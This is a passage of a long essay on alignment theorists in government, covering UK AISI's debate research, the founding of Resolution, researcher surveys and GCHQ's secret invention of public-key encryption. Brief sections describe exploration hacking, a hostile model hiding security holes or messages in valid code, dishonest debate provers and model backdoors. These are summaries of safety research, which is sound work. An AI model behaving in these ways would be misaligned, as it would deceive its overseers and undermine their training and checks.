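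Other work took up more and more of Irving's time. At first he spent about 80% of it on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end he spent 20% on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams. In his first few days, officials asked him to help word the safety commitments AI companies were to make at a summit in Seoul. Irving enjoyed the variety, but a government that hires a theorist to prove theorems would have to protect that person from such requests. Even if none of a theory team's work were secret, meetings could take up its best member's time.

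Some of Irving's advice was confidential. He wrote that much of the activity took place behind the scenes, and added "I assure you it is happening". Outsiders have to take his word for that, although they can check the theory because the team published it.

### Safety cases and their gaps

In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau introduced UK AISI's alignment team as a new group that would do research and fund it. The team worked by sketching a safety case for an alignment method and leaving gaps wherever nobody yet had a proof or an experiment. Each gap became a problem that the team could solve itself or pay an outside specialist to solve.

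Debate was the main example. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that debate had produced a trustworthy system. The developer would have to show that training had taught the system to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers when played well, that the system would behave similarly once people were using it, and that being correct most of the time would be enough for the purpose.

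A capable system could undermine the training by "exploration hacking", deliberately avoiding the behaviour that training is meant to reward. Training can strengthen only behaviour that the system tries, so the system might never learn to debate well. The team hoped that learning theory, or a better understanding of how networks work internally, would show how to prevent this.

The team proposed to continue training the system while people used it, to keep its behaviour from drifting after release. This would correct errors as they appeared, but it would not help where a single dishonest answer could be disastrous, so UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the forum version of the paper, limited this part of the argument to low-stakes uses.

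Another problem, "unexploitable search", concerns tasks with many acceptable answers. Thousands of programs might pass every test a customer sets, and a hostile model could choose one with a security hole or a hidden message to another model. The team wanted an algorithm to randomize the choice among valid answers in the right way, so that the model could not exploit it. Nobody had yet defined "the right way" precisely, which is typical of conceptual alignment research.

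The team seems to have been small. Four people with government email addresses wrote the debate paper, and two of them also had affiliations at New York University and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The whole institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to UK AISI's *About*. But by May 2025 it had, or planned to have, enough theorists that it advertised for someone to manage them.

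### Discussing unfinished theory with outsiders

The team's answer to the obfuscated arguments problem was prover–estimator debate, a protocol Irving developed with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind. One system, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

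Suppose a dishonest prover hides one error in an argument with 100 steps, and the estimator cannot find it. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If these chances are independent, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being true, so the judge has no reason to accept it.

However, an honest prover with 100 sound steps might face the same 37%. The protocol therefore needs stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the final answer. Many real arguments may not be stable, because one wrong step near the beginning can invalidate everything after it.

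UK AISI, a government team, published its May 2025 agenda before it had released the proof that an honest prover can win. In the agenda, the team described the proof as weak in one respect, because the prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which claim to pursue. The team asked whether outside researchers could relax this requirement.

The exchange about systematic human error described earlier took place in the comments on this agenda. The reader who began it did not expect debate to work, but was glad that many of the team's smaller problems would be useful anyway. The government researcher replied that the work had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the alignment problem than before, and found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable. The researcher also suggested that learning theory might be relevant to the errors that remain after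 training, and promised a short post on human error within a week or so. A post on that subject became part of the UK AISI debate series.

Readers later questioned Irving about prover–estimator debate. If the prover knows much more than the estimator, it can steer the argument in ways that the estimator cannot defend against. In replies collected on his LessWrong profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, he explained that the two systems need access to the same heuristics, meaning roughly the same tricks for finding answers, as two copies of one model would have. The paper's mathematics included this assumption as a set of functions that both systems could use, but the word "heuristic" did not appear in the final text. Irving was surprised by the omission. He thought the authors had lived with the assumption for so many years that "we failed to say the thing explicitly".

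Colleagues who share an assumption easily overlook that kind of omission. The readers got the proof's author to state clearly when it would not apply to real systems, though they found no error in the proof itself.

Beth Barnes, who had run early experiments on debate at OpenAI, commented on how to test debate with people. Irving asked her to discuss this privately and in detail with Pfau, because the team wanted more experiments with human participants and thought many of the studies since hers had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

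### The team's output on LessWrong

Members of the team published at least 17 posts on LessWrong between March 2025 and May 2026, according to the lists on Irving's and Jacob Pfau's profiles and in the team's series. Seven advertised the Alignment Project, a fund the team ran. The other ten were about research, and six of those made up the debate series. The agenda also appeared on the Alignment Forum, but the lists do not show how many of the other posts did.

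Readers mostly ignored the funding posts. The five on Pfau's profile had no comments, while the six research posts there had 56 in total, some presumably by the team. The debate safety case had 21 and unexploitable search had 16, far more than the three to six on the agent foundations posts mentioned earlier. The agenda itself had only three comments, but it led to one of the most useful exchanges.

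Pfau kept posting on the site while working in government, and did so more often than before. He started four threads between June 2022 and February 2024, and 11 between March 2025 and May 2026. Part of the increase came from the funding announcements, so it does not show that he did more research.

The team was still publishing shortly before its leaders left. On 14 May 2026, four weeks before the new nonprofit launched, the team posted *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper about how hard it is to catch mistakes when AI systems do alignment research. Irving had already commented that many organisations planned to rely on such research, and that people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes.

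A count of published posts leaves out anything a manager stopped or an author decided not to write. Even so, the team published ten research posts in 15 months and replied to strangers, which is hard to reconcile with tight control over what it could say. The posts show that the British rule requiring permission to discuss official work can be compatible with regular public discussion.

### The founding of Resolution

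Irving left UK AISI in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job his favourite to date and said he had mixed feelings about leaving. He also wrote that friction with the rest of government had "in many ways reduced over time", because officials tend to give a team more freedom when it uses its already unusual freedom to produce results.

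Irving had little reason to list his complaints in public, since people are usually polite when they leave a job and he was going to remain an adviser to the institute. But he brought up friction himself, and his account of how it eased is plausible. It suggests that a new government team should expect its hardest time at the beginning, before it has any results to bargain with.

The new nonprofit launched as Sequent on 10 June 2026 and changed its name to Resolution about two weeks later, because a friend of Irving's had recently founded a company called Sequent. Three of its seven named founders, Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, came from UK AISI. The other four came from Timaeus, the non-profit that applies geometry to machine learning. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile on the website of MATS, which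 trains alignment researchers. UK AISI lost its chief scientist, one of the alignment team's most active public writers and an organiser of its grants at about the same time. Other researchers from the team also joined the new nonprofit.

Irving's family reasons do not explain why his colleagues left, especially since Resolution lets some of its researchers work from London. The founders publicly justified the new organisation by what it could offer, mainly several kinds of theory in one place and heavy spending on AI systems that help with research. They did not complain about government secrecy or pay, but people who hope to keep working with a government might keep such complaints private.

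A $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, made the plan possible. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as the funder's largest AI safety grant. The guaranteed part alone is more than UK AISI's annual budget, which is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Coefficient Giving made its decision six weeks after the first conversation, about half the average time for an American Secret clearance.

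Resolution also promises pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it will not match the equity at leading AI companies. But its founders gave up some advantages of government. UK AISI's staff have priority access to a large national computing programme and can test several leading models before release, while Resolution has to persuade companies to share their models.

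Resolution's founders gave two reasons for staying independent rather than joining an AI company. If they found only obstacles to alignment, they wanted to be free to "yell" about them, which is easier from outside. They also worried that urgent company work would pull them towards the same few approaches as everyone else. They did not discuss staying in government as the alternative, so these reasons are weak evidence that they had felt silenced at UK AISI.

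A government theorist who concluded that no known method could control the next generation of models could warn ministers directly, which few outsiders can do, but would need permission to tell newspapers. A theorist who trusts ministers to act might prefer the government job, while one who expects them to ignore the warning would be better off outside.

The people at Resolution were already publishing their theory when they worked in government at UK AISI, so their plan to publish openly by default is not a clear break. But they now set the publication policy themselves, so a new minister cannot change it.

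Resolution soon attracted theorists who had not come from government. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he was joining Resolution along with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with projects on how minds form concepts, what makes trust legitimate and how to give game theory better foundations. If only 40 people in the world could do the theoretical work a government wants, these five would be an eighth of them.

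In his announcement, Gillen was unusually frank about his new employer, Resolution. He had worried that its plan to automate research might help make AI more capable, and he did not want the team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything Resolution does. He also wrote that delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence was generally a higher priority than technical safety research, including his own. Resolution plans to publish some of the team's future discussions about such disagreements. British civil servants must be politically impartial, and would find it difficult to publish such a statement about a department or its policy.

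### What remains at UK AISI

UK AISI still had an alignment team after the founders left. An August 2026 version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered grant recipients the team's support, although the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

The remaining work seems to be moving away from theory. UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight vacancies in October 2026, and none was specifically for a theorist. The only one under "Alignment" was to lead work on the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Another was for an alignment "red team", a group that looks for failures by attacking a system. The institute was also inviting interest from possible research directors.

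Benjamin Hilton, who co-wrote the debate paper, stayed at least long enough to recruit for the team on AI agents, with Irving as its adviser. UK AISI wrote in the job notice that the team would model how agents could cause harm and look for practical measures the British government could take. It would use expertise found only inside government, especially in the national security community. This work suits a public institute because a nonprofit could not easily do it. It also makes future alignment researchers there more likely to handle secrets than the debate theorists were.

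The institute's leaders have changed too. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced Oliver Ilott. Transformer expected the appointment to bring the institute closer to the intelligence agencies. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair the following month, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

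These appointments are not evidence that the institute has tightened its publication rules. In November 2026 AISI was still offering recruits opportunities to publish and collaborate with outsiders. A theorist who joined now would probably be allowed to post a theorem, but would have fewer colleagues at the institute who could check it.

### Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute

Paul Christiano is probably the best-known alignment theorist to have taken a US government job. He led OpenAI's language model alignment team, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran the contest on eliciting latent knowledge. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI.

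The United States hired Paul Christiano, a theorist, for a job that was not theoretical, and it had not set up a theory team. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes his role as designing and running tests of leading models, particularly for abilities that could affect national security, and advising on reducing risks.

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared for the institute's objectivity because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and whose supporters have funded much of AI safety research. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway. Many alignment theorists have similar links, so a government theory team could face the same objection to several of its hires.

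Christiano had been one of the Alignment Forum's most prolific writers and was still posting long essays about AI policy in 2023. He posted little there in the year after his appointment. The publication rules might explain this, but he might also have been busy with a demanding job in testing or wanted to avoid further controversy.

His name did appear on a theoretical paper about backdoors in September 2024, alongside those of three ARC researchers. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model and triggers with a special input. UK AISI later listed one of the paper's conjectures as an open problem. It concerns whether defending against backdoors can be easier than learning the functions they are hidden in. Because the conjecture was public, he and the theorists at UK AISI could discuss it even though they worked for different governments. However, much of the research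 probably dates from before he joined the government, so the paper does not show that his new job left him time for theory.

NIST last updated its biography of Christiano in April 2024, and the page still uses the institute's old name, so it does not show whether he works there now. ARC continued his line of research without him and posted the no-coincidence conjecture ten months after he took the government job. The field lost less by his move to government than it would have if he had not shared his ideas beforehand.

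### Burns and Fall at CAISI

Collin Burns was another alignment researcher who joined the US government. In 2022 he and colleagues proposed a way to examine a language model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a statement as true. They used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so they did not need people to label answers. This was an early experimental approach to ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He later led research at OpenAI on whether weak supervisors can train stronger models.

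Burns became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the government removed him four days later. That was too soon to judge his work, so his performance cannot have been the reason. Higher pay or a written right to publish would not have protected him. A researcher who leaves a company or a professorship for such a post could lose both jobs within a week.

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director after three months. His resignation is weaker evidence of political risk, because people resign for many reasons and he was not forced out in the same way. But it still meant another change of leader for the staff.

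This would affect theorists even if nobody ever threatened their own jobs. In Irving's account, government friction eased over time because officials saw what his team could do and then gave it more freedom. At CAISI, neither Burns nor Fall stayed long enough for that to happen. A theorist who had agreed with one director on what to publish might have to start again with the next.

### Secrecy, pay and personal reasons

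The British team shows that theorists can work in government without being cut off from public discussion. Its members worked on unclassified problems under managers who wanted them to publish. We can't tell from their experience how they would have coped with prepublication review at an intelligence agency, or with a rule against discussing debate at all.

Irving joined UK AISI although he almost certainly earned less there than at Google DeepMind. His experience fits a wider pattern described by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, who judged that UK AISI had been effective at attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. Keeping them may be harder. Resolution offered UK AISI's theorists better pay, more computing power and more colleagues in their own field, so their departure does not show which of these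 mattered most.

Irving left for personal reasons that will apply to other people too. Many alignment researchers have family or friends in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a team in London or Washington will keep losing some of them even if they like the work. A government could reduce these losses by allowing remote work or opening an office nearby, though neither would be easy for a project that handles secrets.

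The theorists could leave together partly because their research did not need to be done in government. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that some of the institute's work was good because it was done in the UK government, while other work was good simply because talented independent researchers did it. A theorem about debate belongs in the second group, so the team could take its whole programme elsewhere once a private funder would pay for it.

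These cases are too few to show how often secrecy drives theorists away. If a quarter of those who leave government did so because of secrecy, a sample of four leavers would still include none of them about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The departures from UK AISI were also not independent, because the people who left knew each other and joined the same organisation.

Irving was an unusual recruit as well. He had helped invent the method his team studied, and the institute needed his reputation at least as much as he needed the job. Managers might be less patient with an unknown theorist who wanted to post an incomplete proof. The team's public work lasted only about 15 months, which is short for theoretical research. The record also leaves out anyone who refused a government job because of secrecy.

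## What researchers say about taking government posts

No one seems to have surveyed alignment theorists in particular on how many would turn down government jobs, and why. The two best-known surveys of researchers on government work date from 2019 and 2020 and are mostly about military work. Alignment researchers have explained their own reasons in essays and interviews, though those who do so probably hold stronger views than most.

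### Early surveys on military work

*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of people with AI skills at American companies, conducted for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The title quotes one respondent's best reason to take Pentagon money and another's best reason to refuse it.

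One survey was emailed to about 4,000 people and got 160 responses, a rate of 4%. Respondents were asked whether they "generally feel negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. People who didn't respond to the email may have felt differently. If only 19% of them were positive, half the rate among respondents, the overall figure would be about 20%.

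In an experiment within the survey, each respondent also read about one of five imaginary contracts. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to help, compared with 42% (eight people) of the 19 who read about working on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers. Despite the small groups, the gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was too large to put down to chance.

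When Aiken and colleagues asked about the downsides of Pentagon work, the most common answer was discomfort with how the department might use the work. Paperwork, clearances, thin funding and limits on publication were also common. Only one of the 17 people with a negative view of the work (6%) chose clearances, while people with a positive view chose them more often. Clearances seem to matter most to people who have no moral objection to the job, and many alignment theorists might be in that position.

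*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey conducted in September and October 2019. It went to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of it. Respondents rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI "in the best interests of the public", from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73 on average, while the American public had given it 1.56 a year earlier. Researchers trusted their governments more than their militaries, but they trusted scientific associations much more than either, with scores above 2.

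In the same survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own employer took up autonomous weapons. People probably follow through less often than they say they would. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon image-recognition programme, but only a few resigned. The comparison is rough, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

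Zhang and colleagues also asked about secrecy, and 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication. The review in question was a serious discussion of ethics within the institution, which is much milder than a security office's power to refuse publication. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or gave it a higher priority, so alignment researchers may accept some limits more readily than their colleagues. But 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, compared with 22% who thought the same of the trained model. A theory team produces little except descriptions of methods and arguments about them.

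### Newer evidence

Two years after the CSET survey, the think tank RAND published a larger one. According to Executive Gov (2022), RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers from defence contractors, Silicon Valley and alumni of computer science departments, and found no unbridgeable gap between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. CSET put RAND's response rate at 1.1%, and concluded that most technology workers in both surveys were comfortable with Defense Department projects. This somewhat overstates the results of CSET's own survey, where 38% felt positive in general, although 64% were willing to work on the particular contract they read about.

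In April 2026 Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over classified uses of its AI. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a letter opposing such uses. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* put the total at more than 580 employees, including senior researchers at DeepMind. The signatories argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on classified networks with no outside connection. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. That is a third of the number who protested in 2018, but the drop doesn't prove that staff have come to accept military work, because Google has since closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise.

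Some DeepMind staff trying to form a union wanted an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Fortune (2026). A government would lose little by offering its theorists the same right, since few military projects need a specialist in debate.

The largest recent survey of AI researchers is a poor guide to those who work on alignment, and it was not about government jobs. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses they analysed came from just over 4% of those invited. Asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and about another 4% named alignment and control. The sample contains perhaps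 a couple of hundred people with the concerns that lead someone into alignment research.

In late 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, asked 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy about joining the country's planned AI Safety Institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that 90% called an overly bureaucratic culture a deal-breaker, and more than half would refuse to join if the institute had less than $10 million a year. The biggest attraction was strong international connections, which 67.9% said would draw them or people like them. A rule that made it hard to talk to foreigners would therefore weaken that attraction. Cyber Daily gives no response rate, and the respondents included policy specialists, whose work depends less on forum discussion than a theorist's does.

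### From defence work to alignment

Answers about defence work probably understate alignment researchers' willingness to work for a civilian agency. The most common objection was to harmful uses, and a general theorem about debate has no obvious use on a battlefield. Most respondents to CSET's 2020 survey said they would be more willing to do Pentagon work if the money were only for basic research. NIST, which now houses CAISI, was one of the two agencies they liked best, while their ratings of the NSA were slightly negative.

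The surveys also overstate willingness. They asked people about projects they could do for their existing employer, so agreeing did not mean taking a pay cut, moving to Washington or giving up a professorship. Most respondents were engineers or applied researchers, and an engineer who cannot publish still has a working product to show for the year.

The moral objection also applies if the government project is itself building powerful AI. Alignment work on a military model would make that model more reliable, so a researcher who opposes the model's use may not want to do it.

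### Reasons for refusing

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, has written that if he had been a physicist in the 1940s, he might have joined the atomic bomb project to stop Hitler and then watched the bombing of Japan with horror. He drew principles from this for people working on AGI. One is to avoid giving power to unaccountable people or structures. Another is to notice when managers withhold important information or shut a researcher out of decisions. He thinks the safest default in that case is to leave.

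Saunders defines racing as doing something otherwise bad because it is better to win than to let a rival win. By that definition, a theorist who publishes a safety proof for everyone is not racing, but might be if they worked in the kind of programme that the US-China commission called for, because each reassuring result would make it easier to go faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Many of them would presumably dislike a government project whose purpose was to win, but they might be keener on an agency that could slow development.

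Saunders advises people in a race to write down in advance what would make them stop. Following this advice is harder for someone with a clearance, who must keep submitting their writing for review even after resigning.

Researchers may also fear losing their freedom to speak if they work for a company. When Saunders left OpenAI, the company gave him and others agreements under which they could lose their vested shares, worth millions of dollars in some cases, if they criticised it. It kept the agreements secret from current staff. OpenAI retreated after the press reported on them, but press coverage would not release anyone from the Official Secrets Act. A researcher comparing two job offers has reason to read both contracts, though a government's restrictions are harder to undo.

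Some researchers also object because they distrust those in power, an objection that depends on who is in office. Only 31% of respondents to CSET's survey trusted the US government to do what is right most or all of the time, and those with little trust were less positive about Pentagon work. Someone who distrusts an administration can normally wait for the next one, but waiting is less helpful to people who, like Geoffrey Irving, expect superintelligence in two to three years, although he allows that it could take 10 to 20.

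Kokotajlo makes the most specific argument against secret projects, which is that they leave too few people checking safety. If each qualified reader independently has a 1% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, 30 insiders would catch it about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰), while 300 readers, the tenfold increase at the low end of his estimate, would catch it 95% of the time. The insiders would probably do worse than this, because they would have the same managers, read the same documents and want the project to succeed. They could also ask AI systems to look for flaws, but those might be the systems whose honesty is in doubt.

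Kokotajlo also objects that secrecy would concentrate power in whoever controls the project. Outsiders who don't know what the systems can do cannot object to how the owners use them.

This is a strong argument against starting such a project, but a weaker one against joining an existing one. In the same example, a thirty-first insider raises the chance of catching the flaw by about 0.7 percentage points, while one more reader added to 300 outsiders raises it by 0.05. A sceptical theorist would do roughly fifteen times as much good inside, provided that managers listen to objections. If they don't, a theorist who finds the flaw can't tell anyone who would act on it, and Saunders would resign in that situation.

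### Reasons for joining

Irving argued for joining government in a podcast interview with Tom Reed, recorded on 29 June 2026, shortly after leaving government himself. He said of safety researchers at AI companies that "many of them should leave and join governments". His main argument was that companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government or a non-profit. He added that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

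The size of this effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. If a team's value grows with the logarithm of its size, the 11th member adds nearly ten times as much as the 101st. This comparison assumes that both teams do equally useful work and give newcomers the same freedom and computing power, which is often untrue.

Irving expects many researchers to object that nobody else is pursuing their agenda. He thinks they exaggerate this, because colleagues would take up some of the work, and because someone with broad knowledge of safety can advise a government on many subjects. This reply is convincing for an experimentalist on a team of fifty but much less so for a theorist, since Irving himself thinks companies have badly neglected theory. If only three people understand a line of research and one leaves, the other two may not be able to make up for the lost work.

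Irving's argument leaves out another drawback. Elsewhere in the interview, he suggested that companies tend to keep people who trust that good behaviour will carry over to superintelligent systems. If the doubters leave for government, the people who remain may be even more confident that it will.

Governments have information that companies lack. Irving told Reed that some of the evidence about AI risks comes from national security agencies, and that researchers need to work with them to judge those risks well. Saunders says in his essay that nobody should race China on the basis of vague fears, and he wants people who follow the actual construction of Chinese data centres to be involved. Some of these people work in intelligence agencies, and an outside researcher can't easily ask them whether the race is close.

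The chance to influence policy also attracts researchers to government posts. According to Irving, governments sometimes listen only to other governments. UK AISI could show a foreign government its own research alongside work by independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo, and officials took the combination more seriously than they would have taken the independent groups' work alone. Irving also estimates that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could together slow AI development substantially. If so, briefing one of them might achieve more than being a researcher whose work has thousands of readers.

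These benefits go mainly to advisers and people who test models. A theorist trying to prove that honest debaters win has little use for intelligence reports. Influence matters most to theorists when they prove a negative result, such as that a popular training method cannot work, because somebody then has to persuade companies to abandon it.

### Recruiting three particular people

Suppose a project needs three particular theorists. Using invented numbers, say each has a 75% chance of being eligible and, if eligible, an 80% chance of accepting, so each has a 60% chance of joining. If the three cases are independent, the project has only a 21.6% chance (0.6³) of getting all three.

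Substitutes greatly improve the odds only if candidates refuse for separate reasons. Suppose instead that there is a 25% chance of something that deters everyone, such as a ban on publishing or an administration that none of them trusts. Otherwise, each person has an 80% chance of joining, independently of the rest. Each person's overall chance of joining is still 60%.

| Who could fill the three posts | Separate reasons for refusing | One in four chance that everyone refuses |
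|---|---|---|
| Three particular people | 22% | 38% |
| Three particular people, each with one substitute | 59% | 66% |
| Any three of six people | 82% | 74% |
| Any three of ten people | 99% | 75% |

When candidates share reasons for refusing, a project that needs three particular people is more likely to get all of them. In the extreme case, where the three always make the same choice, it gets the whole team 60% of the time. But shared reasons hurt a project with many candidates, because the rules may put everyone off at once. However long its list, its chance of success can't exceed 75%.

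The two middle rows both involve six people. The project does better when each of them can do any of the jobs, but that is often unrealistic in theoretical research. For example, an expert in interactive proofs can't simply replace someone who works on how minds form concepts.

When researchers turn down government posts for reasons particular to them, such as a sick parent or a partner's job, recruiters can look for more candidates. When many researchers share the same reason, recruiters have to change the job, for example by putting a right to publish in the contract. Researchers may also follow colleagues into a job. Five agent foundations researchers moved to Resolution together, and a government that recruited one member of such a group might find it easier to recruit the others.

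A 60% chance of accepting a post may be optimistic for people who already have good jobs. If each person had a 30% chance of accepting and they decided for separate reasons, the project would get three particular people less than 3% of the time, and at least three of a group of ten about 62% of the time.

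## Secret theoretical work on cryptography, the atomic bomb and fusion

Governments have employed theorists in secret before, and enough of their papers are now public to compare their work with outsiders' work on the same problems. The comparison is incomplete because agencies release old successes more readily than ideas they still use or research that led nowhere.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

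Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes that step. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares it to Bob leaving open padlocks at post offices. Anyone can snap one shut on a box, but only Bob has the key. The mathematical version of a padlock is a calculation that anyone can do but only Bob can easily reverse.

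James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, when the armed forces were struggling to distribute huge numbers of secret keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that everyone, including him, thought secure communication obviously needed a secret shared in advance, so nobody looked for an alternative. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report proposing that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line, to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, and then subtract the noise at their own end. The scheme was impractical, but it proved that the receiver needs no shared secret if they take part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether the same could be done with ordinary coded messages, and within minutes he had proved that it could.

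His proof used three enormous tables that anyone, including an eavesdropper, could own. The receiver picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table to get x, and sends x openly. The sender looks up x together with the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z. The receiver then looks up z and k in the third table to get p, which nobody else can do because only the receiver knows k. If the tables are large and random enough, the eavesdropper cannot work backwards. Nobody could build tables that large, so GCHQ needed a calculation to replace them.

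Ellis circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. According to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), the agency's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but had no idea how to use it. Several studies over the next three years produced nothing useful, and Ellis did not know enough number theory to put the proof to use himself.

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after leaving a doctorate in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor described Ellis's problem to him, and he solved it at home that evening. He said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it had helped that he didn't realise how many people had already failed.

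In a small example of his method, the receiver picks two primes, 3 and 5, and publishes their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power 15, divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, 8. The receiver uses the primes to turn 8 back into 2 with a short calculation. An eavesdropper who knows only 15 and 8 has to find the primes first, which is easy for 15 but infeasible if the primes are hundreds of digits long.

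Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, found another method in January 1974 and a simpler version that autumn. In the simpler version, both people know a number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Both can then compute xᵃᵇ and use it as a key. The arithmetic uses a finite number system, where it is hard to recover a from xᵃ.

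Williamson didn't write this up for almost two years. He explained in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he couldn't prove the method secure. He asked colleagues to look for flaws, and regretted that he lacked the background to understand new public research on computational complexity, which bore directly on his problem. He could read those papers but couldn't ask the researchers who wrote them whether his method was sound.

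### What outsiders did with the same ideas

| Idea | At GCHQ | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Agreeing a key over an open line | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
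| Digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message | None in Ellis's history | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

The GCHQ dates come from papers the agency itself began releasing in 1997, but they seem reliable. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Whitfield Diffie accepted the agency's claim, and an NSA memo from October 1976 already mentioned a secret 1974 paper by Williamson.

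GCHQ took 46 months to get from the general idea to a working method of encryption, while the outsiders took ten months. Cocks needed only an evening, so for most of GCHQ's delay nobody with the right training had heard the problem. Diffie and Martin Hellman published the problem, and three people at MIT whom they had not recruited solved it.

Researchers working in the open did not always welcome the idea either. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, proposed a way to agree on a key in public. His professor was unconvinced, and a journal rejected his paper the following year. But Merkle was free to show it to other people, and it eventually reached Hellman and Diffie, while Ellis could only show his work to others at GCHQ and its allies.

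GCHQ also underestimated how close the outsiders were to a working method. *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history by Bomgardner that the NSA published, describes a classified paper from July 1976 in which Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work. The two found a way about a month later.

GCHQ never used its methods in the 1970s, mainly because of cost rather than secrecy. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree a 1,600-bit key, and the agency concluded that special hardware would be too expensive. Cocks still thinks that conclusion was correct. The outsiders had no commercial products until about 1985.

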